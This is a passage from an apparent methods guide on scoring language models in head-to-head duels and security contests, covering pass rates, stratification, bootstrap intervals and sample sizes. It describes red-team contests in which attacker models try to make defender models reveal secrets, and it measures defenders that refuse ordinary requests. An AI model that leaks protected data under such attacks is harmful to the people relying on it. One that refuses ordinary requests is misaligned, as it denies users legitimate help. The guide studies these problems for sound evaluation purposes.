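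Requiring a solver to pass several sets of tests lets fewer bad repairs through but also rejects more good ones. If each of SWE-Duel's three sets wrongly rejected 2% of correct repairs, independently of the others, together they would reject 5.9%.

A strong solver's results can put an upper limit on the share of tasks with impossible tests. GPT-5.5 repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed in SWE-Duel, so at most 1.7% of those tasks had tests that no repair could pass. The result does not limit how many tests were too easy, because those would have raised GPT-5.5's score.

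Repeating the test seldom reveals a fault of either kind, because a program normally gives the same wrong verdict every time. To find the fault, someone has to read the test, or independently write a second one and examine the solutions on which the two disagree. A language model, by contrast, may change its verdict on a second attempt, as both verifiers did in MathDuels, and a majority vote can remove some of its mistakes.

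## What pass rates for each role add

A win rate mixes how well a model writes tasks with how well it solves them. Pass rates for each role separate the two, showing in which role the model won or lost points. They use the same verdicts as the win rate, so they require no extra contests but contain the same judging errors.

### Numerators and denominators

A percentage can change a great deal with its denominator, so evaluators should publish both counts for every rate.

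| Rate | What counts as a pass | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate | Valid tasks | All tasks the author wrote |
| Stump rate | Valid tasks that the opponent failed | All tasks the author wrote |
| Stump rate on valid tasks | Valid tasks that the opponent failed | Valid tasks the author wrote |
| Solve rate | Valid tasks solved | Valid tasks the solver received |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that reached their stated goal | All attacks |
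| Defence rate | Attacks that obtained nothing | All attacks |
| Share of ordinary requests served | Harmless requests answered usefully | All harmless requests |

GPT-5.5 at its low reasoning setting wrote 714 puzzles in The Token Games. Of these, 240 were valid, and 68 of those stumped the opponent. Its stump rate across all its puzzles is 68/714, or 9.5%, which ranks twelfth among the eighteen models. On valid puzzles alone, the rate is 68/240, or 28.3%, which ranks fifth. Henniger and Poesia publish both figures, but in different tables.

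Rates with similar names can also rest on different definitions of a valid task. MathDuels kept 98.1% of its problems, while 71.8% of the puzzles in The Token Games were valid. MathDuels keeps a sound problem even if the model that wrote it gave a wrong answer, so its higher rate doesn't show that its models were more careful authors.

### A strong solver that loses duels

Solve rate and Elo rating can put two models in opposite orders. In the earlier comparison, GPT-5.5 at its low setting comes fifth by solve rate but fourteenth by Elo, while Claude Haiku 4.5 comes fifteenth by solve rate but eleventh by Elo. The appendix counts from Henniger and Poesia break down the puzzles that caused this reversal.

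| | GPT-5.5, low setting | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid puzzles | 474 | 23 |
| Valid puzzles the opponent solved | 172 | 678 |
| Valid puzzles the opponent failed | 68 | 13 |

Apart from its invalid puzzles, GPT-5.5 did better than Haiku in both roles. If those 474 puzzles had been valid but so easy that every opponent solved them, GPT-5.5 would have conceded 53 points instead of 527 and still scored 287.

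At its highest reasoning setting, the same model wrote only 69 invalid puzzles. Moving to the low setting cut its validity rate from 90% to 34%, but its solve rate by only eight percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7, the other model entered at two settings, showed a milder version of the pattern, with its validity rate falling from 95% to 82% and its solve rate from 92.0% to 85.5%. Two models are not enough to establish a rule, but in both cases less reasoning lowered the validity rate more than the solve rate, so the solve rate alone would not have shown most of the decline.

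Across the tournament, opponents solved 55.6% of the puzzles and 28.2% were invalid, but few models resemble this average. Haiku and Qwen3-Coder rarely stumped their opponents, with stump rates of 1.8% and 0.6%, but for different reasons. Most of Haiku's puzzles were too easy, while 678 of Qwen3-Coder's 714 were invalid. To improve, Haiku would need to write harder puzzles and Qwen3-Coder would need to get its own solutions right.

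The Elo ratings correlate more closely with the stump rate than with the solve rate, with rank correlations of about 0.91 and 0.82, calculated from the published table. GPT-5.5 at the low setting accounts for almost half of the disagreement between the Elo and solve-rate rankings.

A high stump rate doesn't prove that a model can solve the puzzles it writes, because it can start from an answer and build the puzzle around it. GPT-5.4 once asked for a divisor of a very large number, and its own answer was the prime 2^127 − 1. Multiplying by a known prime is far easier than finding that prime from the product. Henniger and Poesia gave every model its own valid puzzles again without its notes, and GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of them. Neither the opponent nor GPT-5.4 itself could solve about one in seven of GPT-5.4's valid puzzles.

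### Solvers and authors in MathDuels

Models also rank differently as solvers and as authors in MathDuels. GPT-5.4 is the best solver but ranks second overall to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best author. The gaps are larger further down the ratings that Xu and colleagues publish. Grok 4.20 is seventh of nineteen as a solver and last as an author, while Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting is last as a solver and eighth as an author. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings is about 0.59. Henniger and Poesia report a correlation of 0.81 between the two roles in The Token Games, where they measure both by win rate.

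The overall MathDuels score weights solver and author ratings equally, but solving influences the ranking more because solver ratings span 1,004 points (1264 to 2268) and author ratings only 604. The author rating is therefore a better guide for choosing a model to write exam questions, since the overall score could favour a good solver that writes easy problems.

### Crashes, timeouts and missing answers

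Sometimes a model doesn't return an answer that the judge can mark. Suppose a solver receives 500 valid tasks, returns a usable answer to 450 and gets 405 right. Its solve rate is 90% if the evaluator leaves out the 50 missing answers and 81% if they count as wrong. If all 50 had been right, the rate would have been 91%. Publishing the three counts lets readers work out any of these figures.

The choice matters most when failures are concentrated in a few models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports a security competition in which teams submitted attackers and defenders built around the same language model, gpt-oss-20b. In each battle, the attacker tried to make the defender break a rule of its task, such as keeping a password secret. The defender's software crashed, timed out or returned an error in 838 of the 18,422 battles, and the competition recorded all of these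 as wins for the attacker.

The last column of the next table shows results for one team's defender, labelled T10, which completed only 438 of its 882 scheduled battles. Two of the column's three figures are estimates that treat the other 444 battles as software failures.

| Treatment of a defender failure | Attacker wins, all battles | Attack success rate, all battles | Attack success rate against T10 |
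|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's win | 4,277 of 18,422 | 23.2% | about 53% |
| Successful defence | 3,439 of 18,422 | 18.7% | about 3% |
| Left out | 3,439 of 17,584 | 19.6% | 5.7% |

The overall rate changes by less than five percentage points, but T10 goes from the worst of the 21 defenders under the first rule to the best under the other two. Jain and colleagues leave the failures out of their main results. That is reasonable for measuring security, because a crash reveals nothing. But a company that deployed T10 would find that it failed to respond about half the time, so the failure rate should be reported next to the attack success rate. Leaving out failures also assumes they are unrelated to the attacks. If a long, elaborate attack is more likely both to crash the defender and to succeed, the remaining battles make the defender look safer than it is.

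When an evaluator can't tell how an unfinished contest would have ended, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. In a separate experiment by the same team, thirteen of 945 battles stopped early without a valid success. The attack success rate was 11.4% counting all thirteen as failures and 12.8% counting them all as successes.

A model can fail a puzzle by giving the right answer in the wrong format. In one Token Games turn, a Claude Opus model found the text that the puzzle required but lost because it added formatting marks around it. Counting such answers separately would show how much of a low solve rate comes from formatting errors.

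### Opponents choose the tasks

A model's solve rate in a duel depends partly on its opponents, because they wrote the puzzles. This gives an advantage to the models that write the best puzzles, since they never have to solve their own.

GPT-5.4 wrote the hardest puzzles in The Token Games. It solved 98.9% of the valid puzzles it received, while GPT-5.5 at its highest setting solved 97.6%. If each model had also received a fair share of its own valid puzzles (about 39 for GPT-5.4 and 38 for GPT-5.5) and had solved them as often as it did in the retest without notes, the solve rates would have been 97.6% and 97.5%. GPT-5.4's lead as a solver may therefore come entirely from not receiving its own puzzles.

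Authors can see the earlier turns of the duel, so they may also treat opponents differently. GPT-5.4 received 156 more invalid puzzles than GPT-4o did, partly because GPT-4o wrote many invalid puzzles and did not have to play itself. But if each author's validity rate were the same against every opponent, this would explain a difference of only about 29. The rest suggests that authors took more risks against the stronger solver. The two models' solve rates therefore probably come from puzzles of different difficulty, and the real gap between them may be even wider.

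Puzzles also get harder during a duel. Opponents solved 84% of the valid puzzles in the first turn and 74% in the last, so a longer duel would probably give a lower solve rate, even for the same two models.

### Fixed solvers as a reference

Henniger and Poesia made the results depend less on opponents by giving the valid puzzles from all the duels to the same three solvers: GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning and Qwen3.8 27B. Each solver saw only a puzzle and general instructions, without the history of the duel. The solvers made 27,656 attempts in total and succeeded in 72% of them.

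| Author | Stump rate, all puzzles | Stump rate, valid puzzles | Fixed solvers' failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 64.3% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 38.2% | 42.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, low setting | 9.5% | 28.3% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 4% |

Ranking the eighteen authors by the three solvers' average failure rate gives almost the same order as the duels, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that the difficulty came from the puzzles and not from quirks of particular opponents. Puzzles from later turns were also harder for the three solvers, which confirms that the authors had raised the difficulty.

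The 0.99 correlation applies only to valid puzzles. It falls to about 0.85 when the stump rate is calculated over all puzzles. GPT-5.5 at the low setting wrote the fourth-hardest set of valid puzzles according to the fixed solvers, but it ranks twelfth by stump rate over all puzzles. Fixed solvers measure how hard an author's valid tasks are, so the validity rate is still needed alongside them.

Fixed solvers can also be used to compare puzzle difficulty between tournaments. If the same three solvers, with the same settings, failed on 40% of the puzzles in a future tournament instead of 28%, the puzzles would have become harder for them. But the solvers can't be too weak or too strong. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning solved only 13 of GPT-5.4's 670 puzzles, so its pass rate could hardly fall further if the puzzles got harder. It was also one of the eighteen puzzle authors, and some of the puzzles it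 attempted were its own.

Comparing solvers requires a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. MathDuels comes close, since each model attempts all the problems except its own. But 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model that attempted them, which limits how far apart the solve rates can be. If two models had overall solve rates of 90% and 95%, their rates on the other 61% would be about 84% and 92%, a gap of eight points instead of five.

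### Agreement with outside tests

Tests that people wrote offer another check on the duels. Henniger and Poesia compared their Elo ratings with published scores on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Elo | 95% interval | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.91 | 40.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.90 | 49.7% |
| TextQuests (text adventure games) | 0.77 | 0.31 to 0.96 | 42.2% |
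| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.93 | 92.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.97 | 65.0% |

The last column illustrates why such correlations support a ranking of the models but not an estimate of how well any of them performs. GPT-5.4 has the highest Elo rating and the highest solve rate in The Token Games, yet its scores on the five benchmarks range from 40% to 92%.

The intervals are wide because each comparison covers only 13 to 17 models. Henniger and Poesia also calculate correlations for separate author and solver ratings, which makes fifteen in all. In their table, five of the fifteen have p-values above the usual limit of 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which allows for the number of tests, although they write that all fifteen remain significant. All fifteen pass the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so the general agreement is still believable.

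The two roles may relate differently to outside tests. The stump rate correlates at 0.90 with ARC-AGI-2 but only 0.57 with SWE-Bench Pro, while the solver win rate correlates at 0.80 with both. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance.

Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, tested 52 models in six elimination games and found a correlation of only 0.37 between the models' total pass rates and their Chatbot Arena results. They suggest that the games measure a largely separate ability. The elimination format may partly explain the low correlation, because about two-thirds of the models were eliminated in the first game, a test of following instructions, and could not score in the later ones. In the game where models set each other questions, almost all were better at answering than at writing questions the others could not answer, much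 as in The Token Games.

### Attack and defence

In a security test, the attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in the 945 battles mentioned earlier. An attacker could make up to fifteen attempts per battle, and it saw the defender's replies. The attack success rate was 0.3% if only the first attempt counted and 11.4% if all fifteen did, and it was still rising at the fifteenth attempt. Researchers who publish a rate should therefore state whether its denominator is attempts or battles, and how many attempts each battle allowed.

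A defence rate can be high even when the defender does nothing. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) connects an attacker and a defender to a third model, the target, which holds invented secrets. The defender can block an attack or filter the target's reply, but the target can also refuse without help. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence had a defence rate of 100%, although it blocked nothing and the target refused every attack unaided. The attributed defence rate, which counts only the attacks that the defender blocked or filtered, was 0%.

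The choice of target can therefore decide the result. The same attacker faced four defences on several targets, with these attack success rates on two of them:

| Defence | Target 2 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage classifier, large model | 3.3% | 0% |
| Three-stage classifier, small model | 0% | 0% |
| Single yes-or-no filter, large model | 0% | 63.3% |
| Single yes-or-no filter, small model | 0% | 70.0% |

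The weakest defence, in the last row, looks perfect on Target 2 but fails in 21 of 30 rounds on Target 4. Target 2 resisted nearly everything on its own, so results on it can't separate good defences from poor ones, just as a mathematics problem that every model solves can't separate good models from poor ones. Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and results can vary between runs. Shen and colleagues ran the weakest defence three times on another target and got failure rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. That variation is much smaller than the gap between 0% on Target 2 and 70% on Target 4.

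#### Defences that break the service

A defender can also stop attacks by making the system useless. *RvB* (2026) separates true defence success, in which the defender fixes the weakness and the service still works, from fake defence success, in which the attack fails only because the fix broke the service.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, show how much this requirement matters. They ran 23 contests between two teams of AI agents. Each team defended its own computer while attacking an identical one that belonged to the other team. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, so the model's win rate against itself had to be 50%. The rates for each role were more informative:

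| Criterion | Share of the 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one weakness | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender also had no intrusion | 15.2% |

Defence looks easier than attack under the loosest criterion, but not once the service has to stay available. Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence under the two stricter criteria. This doesn't show that the two are equally hard, since there were only 46 entries and fixing one weakness is a different task from breaking in.

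Twelve of the 23 contests were draws, and only three of the eleven wins came from capturing a flag, a file that proves access to the other team's machine. The other eight came from points for keeping the service available, so they are not evidence of attacking skill.

#### Defences that refuse everything

A defender that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless. Jain and colleagues therefore also gave the competition's defenders ordinary requests, and a language model judged whether each reply answered the question and was helpful. The median team passed 96.6% of these checks on the first attempt. Allowing up to three attempts, with a new question each time, raised this to 99.1%, but the first-attempt rate is closer to what a user who asks once would experience.

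| Defender | Attack success rate | Ordinary requests served, first attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12 | 8.5% | 97.8% | 100% |
| T13 | 8.8% | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| T02 | 18.3% | 70.8% | 89.6% |
| Organisers' baseline | 29.6% | 97.1% | 99.6% |

T12 and T13 stopped attacks about equally well, but T12 served more ordinary requests. T02 was less secure than T12 and much less helpful. Across all teams, the correlation between the attack success rate and the share of ordinary requests served with retries was only 0.09, so the safer defenders did not generally get their results by refusing everything.

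The check is limited because the ordinary requests came from different scenarios than the attacks, and the teams may have changed their defenders between the two tests. Ideally, an evaluator would mix ordinary requests and attacks in one test, so that a defender could treat them differently only by detecting the attacks.

### Reading the two measures together

A win rate is high or low compared with 50%, while a pass rate is high or low compared with what the job requires. The four combinations have different likely explanations:

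| Win rate | Solve rate | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model solves most of what it meets and outscores its opponents | Whether the tasks are hard enough, using fixed solvers or an outside test |
| High | Low | The opponents are even weaker, or they gave away points with invalid tasks | Forfeits received, and the solve rate on a fixed set of tasks |
| Low | High | The model loses points as an author, or a small disadvantage per turn costs it many matches | Its validity rate, its stump rate and the length of a match |
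| Low | Low | The tasks are too hard for the model, or its answers reach the judge in an unusable form | Missing and badly formatted answers, then results on easier tasks |

GPT-5.4 belongs in the first row of the table. Its solve rate is so close to the maximum that the win rate is useful because it also reflects performance in the other role. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting differ by only 1.3 percentage points in solve rate but by 301 Elo points. Most of the Elo difference comes from their stump rates, which are 60.4% and 38.2% respectively.

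Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of the second row. In CodeClash, it had the highest rating but won no rounds against the expert human's program. The result against the expert is more useful than the rating for deciding whether the model could replace that expert.

GPT-5.5 at its low setting fits the third row. It would be a poor choice for writing puzzles with reliable solutions, but a good one for solving puzzles from other sources. The reverse may hold for a model in the second row if it wins by writing valid tasks that its opponents fail to solve.

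GPT-4o had the lowest Elo rating and the lowest solve rate in The Token Games. It was also weak as an author, since the three fixed solvers averaged 96% on its valid puzzles. An evaluator should test GPT-4o on the puzzles that Haiku wrote, which almost every other solver found easy, before concluding that it can't solve programming puzzles at all.

For a defender, the defence rate replaces the solve rate, and the table also needs a column for the share of ordinary requests served. Without that column, readers can't tell an excellent defender from one that refuses everything, because both can have high win and defence rates.

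## Comparing within strata, and how certain the result is

Pass rates can mislead if two models were given different mixtures of tasks, because one may have had more hard tasks. Stratification corrects for this by comparing the models only on contests of the same kind. The result is still based on a limited number of contests, so it needs a margin of error.

### An example in full

The method has four steps:

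1. List the circumstances that affect the result and differed between the models, such as the opponent or author, the role, the type of task and the judge.
2. Divide the contests into groups, called strata, that are alike in those respects.
3. Calculate each model's pass rate in every group.
4. Average the rates with the same weights for every model, and choose those weights before looking at the results.

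Suppose solvers A and B each attempt 100 valid tasks. The tasks come from two authors, X and Y, and Y's are harder.

| | Author X's tasks | Author Y's tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Solver B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

B seems better by six percentage points, even though A has the higher rate on each author's tasks. If both authors get equal weight, A's rate is (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75% and B's is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%, so A leads by 15 points.

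Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison goes one way in every group and the other way in the total. It can happen only when the groups differ in difficulty and the models were tested on them in different proportions. In this example, A gains 15 points from its higher solve rates but loses 21 from its harder mix of problems, which leaves it six points behind.

A is better on both authors' tasks, so it ranks first however the two sets of tasks are weighted, as long as both solvers get the same weights. The earlier ranking reversed when the opponent pool changed because each model was better against a different kind of opponent.

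### What the weights mean

The size of A's lead still depends on the weights:

| Weight on X | Weight on Y | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (B's schedule) | 20% | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 20% (A's schedule) | 80% | 66% | 48% | 18 points |
| 10% | 90% | 63% | 44% | 19 points |

The row with equal weights shows how the solvers would compare if they received as many tasks from X as from Y. The 20/80 row shows how B would probably have done on A's schedule. A company that expects nine in ten of its tasks to resemble Y's should use the last row.

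The same solver leads in every row of this example, but that won't always happen. When each model leads in some groups, an evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the rates can decide which model wins.

### Equal weights in a medical comparison

For example, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Physicians compared two systems' answers at a time to questions from their own specialty, without knowing which systems had written them, and could call the answers equal. The main question set has 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence.

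Feng and colleagues wanted precise results for OpenEvidence, so they sampled it more often than the others, with a weight of one third. If the other three systems shared the rest equally, OpenEvidence would have made up about 45% of each general model's opponents instead of a third. OpenEvidence was also the strongest system, so the raw results would have made the general models look worse than they were. The researchers therefore reweighted the comparisons so that every pair of systems counted equally. The head-to-head rates needed no correction because each one covers a single pair.

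The main measure is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, it was 24.7% for OpenEvidence, −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. If ties count as half a win, these are win rates of about 62%, 49%, 49% and 39%. The four differences add up to zero, as they should when all pairs count equally, because every win for one system is a loss for another.

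Even when the pairs have equal weights, a combined figure depends on the proportion of questions from each source. On questions from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1%, so it is more useful to publish a figure for each source. Feng and colleagues also separated physicians with an OpenEvidence account from those without one, in case users preferred a familiar style. OpenEvidence led in both groups, but by less among non-users.

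These checks matter because OpenEvidence supplied the main set of questions and ran the survey, although the researchers were not affiliated with it. But stratification can't correct for unrecorded differences. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and the 149 who completed the evaluation may differ from the rest in ways other than specialty or account status.

### Where stratification fails

If B had attempted none of Y's tasks, it would have no pass rate for that group. The evaluator could drop Y for both solvers, but the comparison would then cover only X's tasks. A single attempt would be hardly better, because B's equal-weight rate would be 90% if it passed and 40% if it failed.

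Groups become this small quickly when an evaluator adds factors. In The Token Games, each model attempted 42 puzzles from each opponent, including invalid ones. Dividing these by turn in the duel, from 1 to 14, leaves three puzzles per group. The medical study has 1,156 comparisons, but 30 specialties and six pairs of systems make 180 groups, averaging about six comparisons each. Evaluators can merge similar groups or fit a regression, which compensates for small groups by assuming that effects in one group carry over to others.

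A more serious mistake is to define the groups by the outcome. Suppose an evaluator calls a task "easy" if solver A passed it and "hard" if A failed. A's pass rate is then 100% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones, whatever its ability. Measuring difficulty by the share of all models that passed, including A, causes a milder form of the same bias. Measuring it with an independent set of solvers avoids this problem.

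Dividing comparisons by a feature of the answers can also mislead, because that feature may be part of the reason an answer won. Feng and colleagues divided their comparisons by whether a system's answer was longer or shorter than its rival's. All four systems had positive win differences for accuracy and completeness when their answers were longer. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, so length may explain some of its poor results. But a longer answer may be more complete because it contains more useful information. Removing the effect of length would then remove part of what the physicians were asked to judge. The researchers sensibly used this comparison as a check and kept the undivided result as their main finding.

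### The margin of error

If the attempts are independent, the variance of a stratified pass rate is

Var = Σ W_h² · p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

where W_h is the weight of group h, p_h is the pass rate in it and n_h is the number of attempts. The square root of the variance is the standard error. For solver A with equal weights, the calculation is

0.25 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 80 = 0.0019

which gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. B's is 5.9 points. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, so A's 15-point lead has a standard error of 7.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 29 points.

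More than half of that variance comes from B's 20 attempts at Y's tasks, because they are only a tenth of all the attempts but count for half of B's rate. If each solver had attempted 50 tasks from each author, the standard error for the same 200 attempts would have been 6.0 points. Stratification can correct for an unbalanced schedule afterwards, but a balanced schedule gives a more precise estimate from the same number of attempts.

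### Why turns are not independent

The formula treats every attempt as separate evidence, but turns in a contest between models are often related in three ways.

When several solvers attempt the same task, the standard error depends on how correlated their results are. In MathDuels, eighteen solvers attempted each problem, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's thirty problems produced up to 540 marks, with an average solve rate of 62.9%. If the marks were independent, the standard error would be 2.1 percentage points. If the solvers always passed or failed a problem together, there would effectively be only thirty observations, and the standard error would be 8.8 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two.

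Tasks from one author also resemble each other. An author may write many cryptography puzzles that expose the same weakness in a solver, so ten of them give less evidence about the solver's general ability than ten puzzles on different subjects.

Finally, models adapt during a duel. As models in The Token Games write harder puzzles, they make more mistakes. 22.5% of puzzles were invalid in the first turn and 29.0% in the fourth, after which the share stayed roughly level. If a model finds a kind of puzzle that its opponent can't solve, it can use that kind again, so one discovery can decide several turns.

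A simple formula shows how much this matters. If results come in clusters of m, and any two results in a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a rate is larger than the independent formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the attempts by A and B came from ten-turn duels, so each duel contains five attempts by the same solver, and the correlation between those attempts is 0.2. The variance is then multiplied by 1.8. The standard error of A's lead rises from 7.3 to 9.8 points, and the 95% interval becomes −4 to 34, so we can no longer rule out that B is as good as A.

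Testing two solvers on the same tasks can also make the gap between their pass rates more certain, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both rates and has less effect on the gap. Suppose solvers with pass rates of 75% and 60% attempt the same 100 tasks. The standard error of the gap is 6.5 percentage points if their results are uncorrelated, but 4.6 points if the correlation is 0.5.

### Resampling whole duels or task sets

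The correlation is seldom known, so evaluators often use the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty from the data. They draw a new set of contests at random from the real ones, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the rates or ratings and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

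The computer has to draw whole clusters, because drawing single turns would treat related turns as independent, which usually makes the interval too narrow. Each cluster should be a duel if turns depend on the duel's history, or a task with every solver's result on it if many solvers attempt the same tasks. To preserve the strata, the computer draws the original number of clusters from each one.

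The choice of resampling unit also determines which kind of variation the interval measures. Feng and colleagues resampled questions for their main intervals, which show how much the results might change with a new set of questions. They then resampled physicians to see how much the results might change with new judges. Resampling tasks within each author's set shows how much the result might change if the same authors wrote more tasks. A claim about tasks from authors in general requires resampling the authors, each with their complete task set. Two authors, X and Y, are too few for that, so A's lead applies only to their tasks.

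The bootstrap is unreliable when there are very few clusters or when every result is the same. Resampling seven wins out of seven always produces seven wins, which would wrongly suggest that the true win rate is certain to be 100%.

### How certain three published rankings are

#### Age of LLM

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) describes a strategy game in which two models try to destroy each other's base on a partly hidden map. GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches. Ricci gives its win rate a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.00, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact and works even when there are no losses. The lower limit is the win rate p at which seven straight wins would happen only 2.5% of the time, so p⁷ = 0.025 and p = 0.59. A win rate of 0.59 is equivalent to an Elo lead of only about 63 points over an average opponent in those matches.

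The schedule also adds uncertainty. Fifteen models played 54 matches, and each model played between three and fifteen. There are 105 possible pairs, so at least 51 never met, and stratifying by opponent would leave most groups empty. Ricci calls the ranking preliminary and recommends at least 20 matches per pair, with the models swapping sides. Fifteen models would need at least 2,100 matches.

Ricci also fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to account for the different opponents. The ranking by these ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the ranking by points per match, but he warns against treating this as confirmation because both rankings come from the same few results.

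The rules of the game changed during data collection, so it makes sense to stratify the matches by version. All 18 matches on the early versions ended in a nuclear victory, compared with 28 of the 36 on later ones. Nuclear victories made up 85% of all matches, but Ricci treats the later versions' 78% as the main estimate because the early rules made other kinds of victory harder.

#### MathDuels

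Xu and colleagues drew 10,000 bootstrap samples, stratified so that each author kept the same number of problems. They then calculated the best and worst rank each model could have with every rating free to vary within its 95% interval. Across the nineteen models, the two ranks were 5.05 places apart on average.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high setting | 1919 | 1856 to 2000 | 1 to 2 |
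| GPT-5.4, high setting | 1870 | 1798 to 1975 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high setting | 1593 | 1533 to 1658 | 4 to 12 |
| Grok 4.20, high setting | 1485 | 1443 to 1534 | 7 to 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low setting | 1245 | 1178 to 1303 | 16 to 19 |

The benchmark clearly separates the top models from the bottom ones, but not first place from second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is seventh on the published list, but its true rank could be anywhere from fourth to twelfth.

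These ranges are deliberately cautious. If two independent ratings have equally wide intervals that just touch, the gap between them is already 2.8 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of about two. Calculating the difference between two models in each bootstrap sample would give a more precise comparison. But every sample contains the same nineteen models, so the intervals do not show how the ratings would change with other authors or solvers.

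#### The Token Games

Henniger and Poesia measured reproducibility by running the whole tournament three times, so each of the 306 pairings, counting the two starting orders separately, had three duels. The result was the same all three times in 61% of the pairings. In 17.6%, the same model won at least once and lost at least once, and in the remaining 21% or so, the results were a mix of draws and wins for one side. If every duel were a coin flip with no draws, only 25% of the pairings would have given the same result three times.

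Much of this stability comes from one-sided pairings. GPT-4o, the lowest-rated model, had the same result three times in 97% of its pairings, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.20, about a third of the pairings reversed.

The rankings were steadier than the results of individual duels because each model's rating combines results against seventeen opponents. Any two of the three tournaments had a rank correlation of 0.95. The researchers estimated the reliability of all three combined with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows when a test is made longer, and got 3 × 0.95 / (1 + 2 × 0.95) = 0.98.

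The correlation across eighteen models with very different abilities can be high even when the order of closely ranked models is uncertain. When Henniger and Poesia resampled the duels, GPT-5.4 finished first and GPT-5.5 second in 97% of the samples, but the same three models made up the top three in only 61%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in third and fourth place, are 26 Elo points apart, and each has a margin of error of roughly 90 to 100 points.

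### How many games are enough

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, use a result called Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed win rate is likely to be from the true one. If p is the true win rate and p̂ is the rate observed in n independent games, then

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05, which gives

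n = ln(40) / (2ε²)

A margin of five percentage points means ε = 0.05, so n = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8. An evaluator therefore needs 738 independent games to guarantee that a single win rate is within five points of the truth. Halving the margin takes four times as many games:

| Margin | Independent games needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 |
| 5 points | 738 |
| 2.5 points | 2,952 |

The bound holds for any true win rate and allows draws to count as half a win, which makes it conservative. It requires 738 games to estimate one model's win rate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If there are no draws, the usual normal approximation requires 385 games for the same margin when the true rate is 50%, and 139 when it is 90%. To have 95% confidence in eighteen models' rates at once, the bound requires 1,316 games for each.

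Pechon-Elkins and Chun assume independence between whole games, not between turns, so 53 duels of 14 turns each count as 53 observations rather than 742.

Each model in The Token Games played 102 duels, so the bound guarantees its win rate only to within 13.4 points. For the six duels between any two models, the margin is 55 points, which is too wide to be useful. The actual uncertainty in a model's overall win rate is much smaller, because many pairings are one-sided and every model follows the same balanced schedule. The variation that Henniger and Poesia found between repeated duels implies a standard error of two to three points over 102 duels.

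Reliably detecting a small advantage also takes more games than measuring the win rate to within a margin of the same size. A lead of 50 Elo points means a win rate of about 57.2%, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that 356 games are enough for a margin of 7.2 points. With that many games, though, the observed rate would be more than 7.2 points above 50% only about half the time.

### Errors that more games do not reduce

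These margins cover only chance variation, so they miss a judge's bias and any other mistake that affects every contest in the same way. The same audit found a large mistake of this kind in 1,855 games that Pechon-Elkins and Chun had run among seven models, with a limit of 1,024 tokens on each response. Some models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. In a bluffing game, it replaced 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves.

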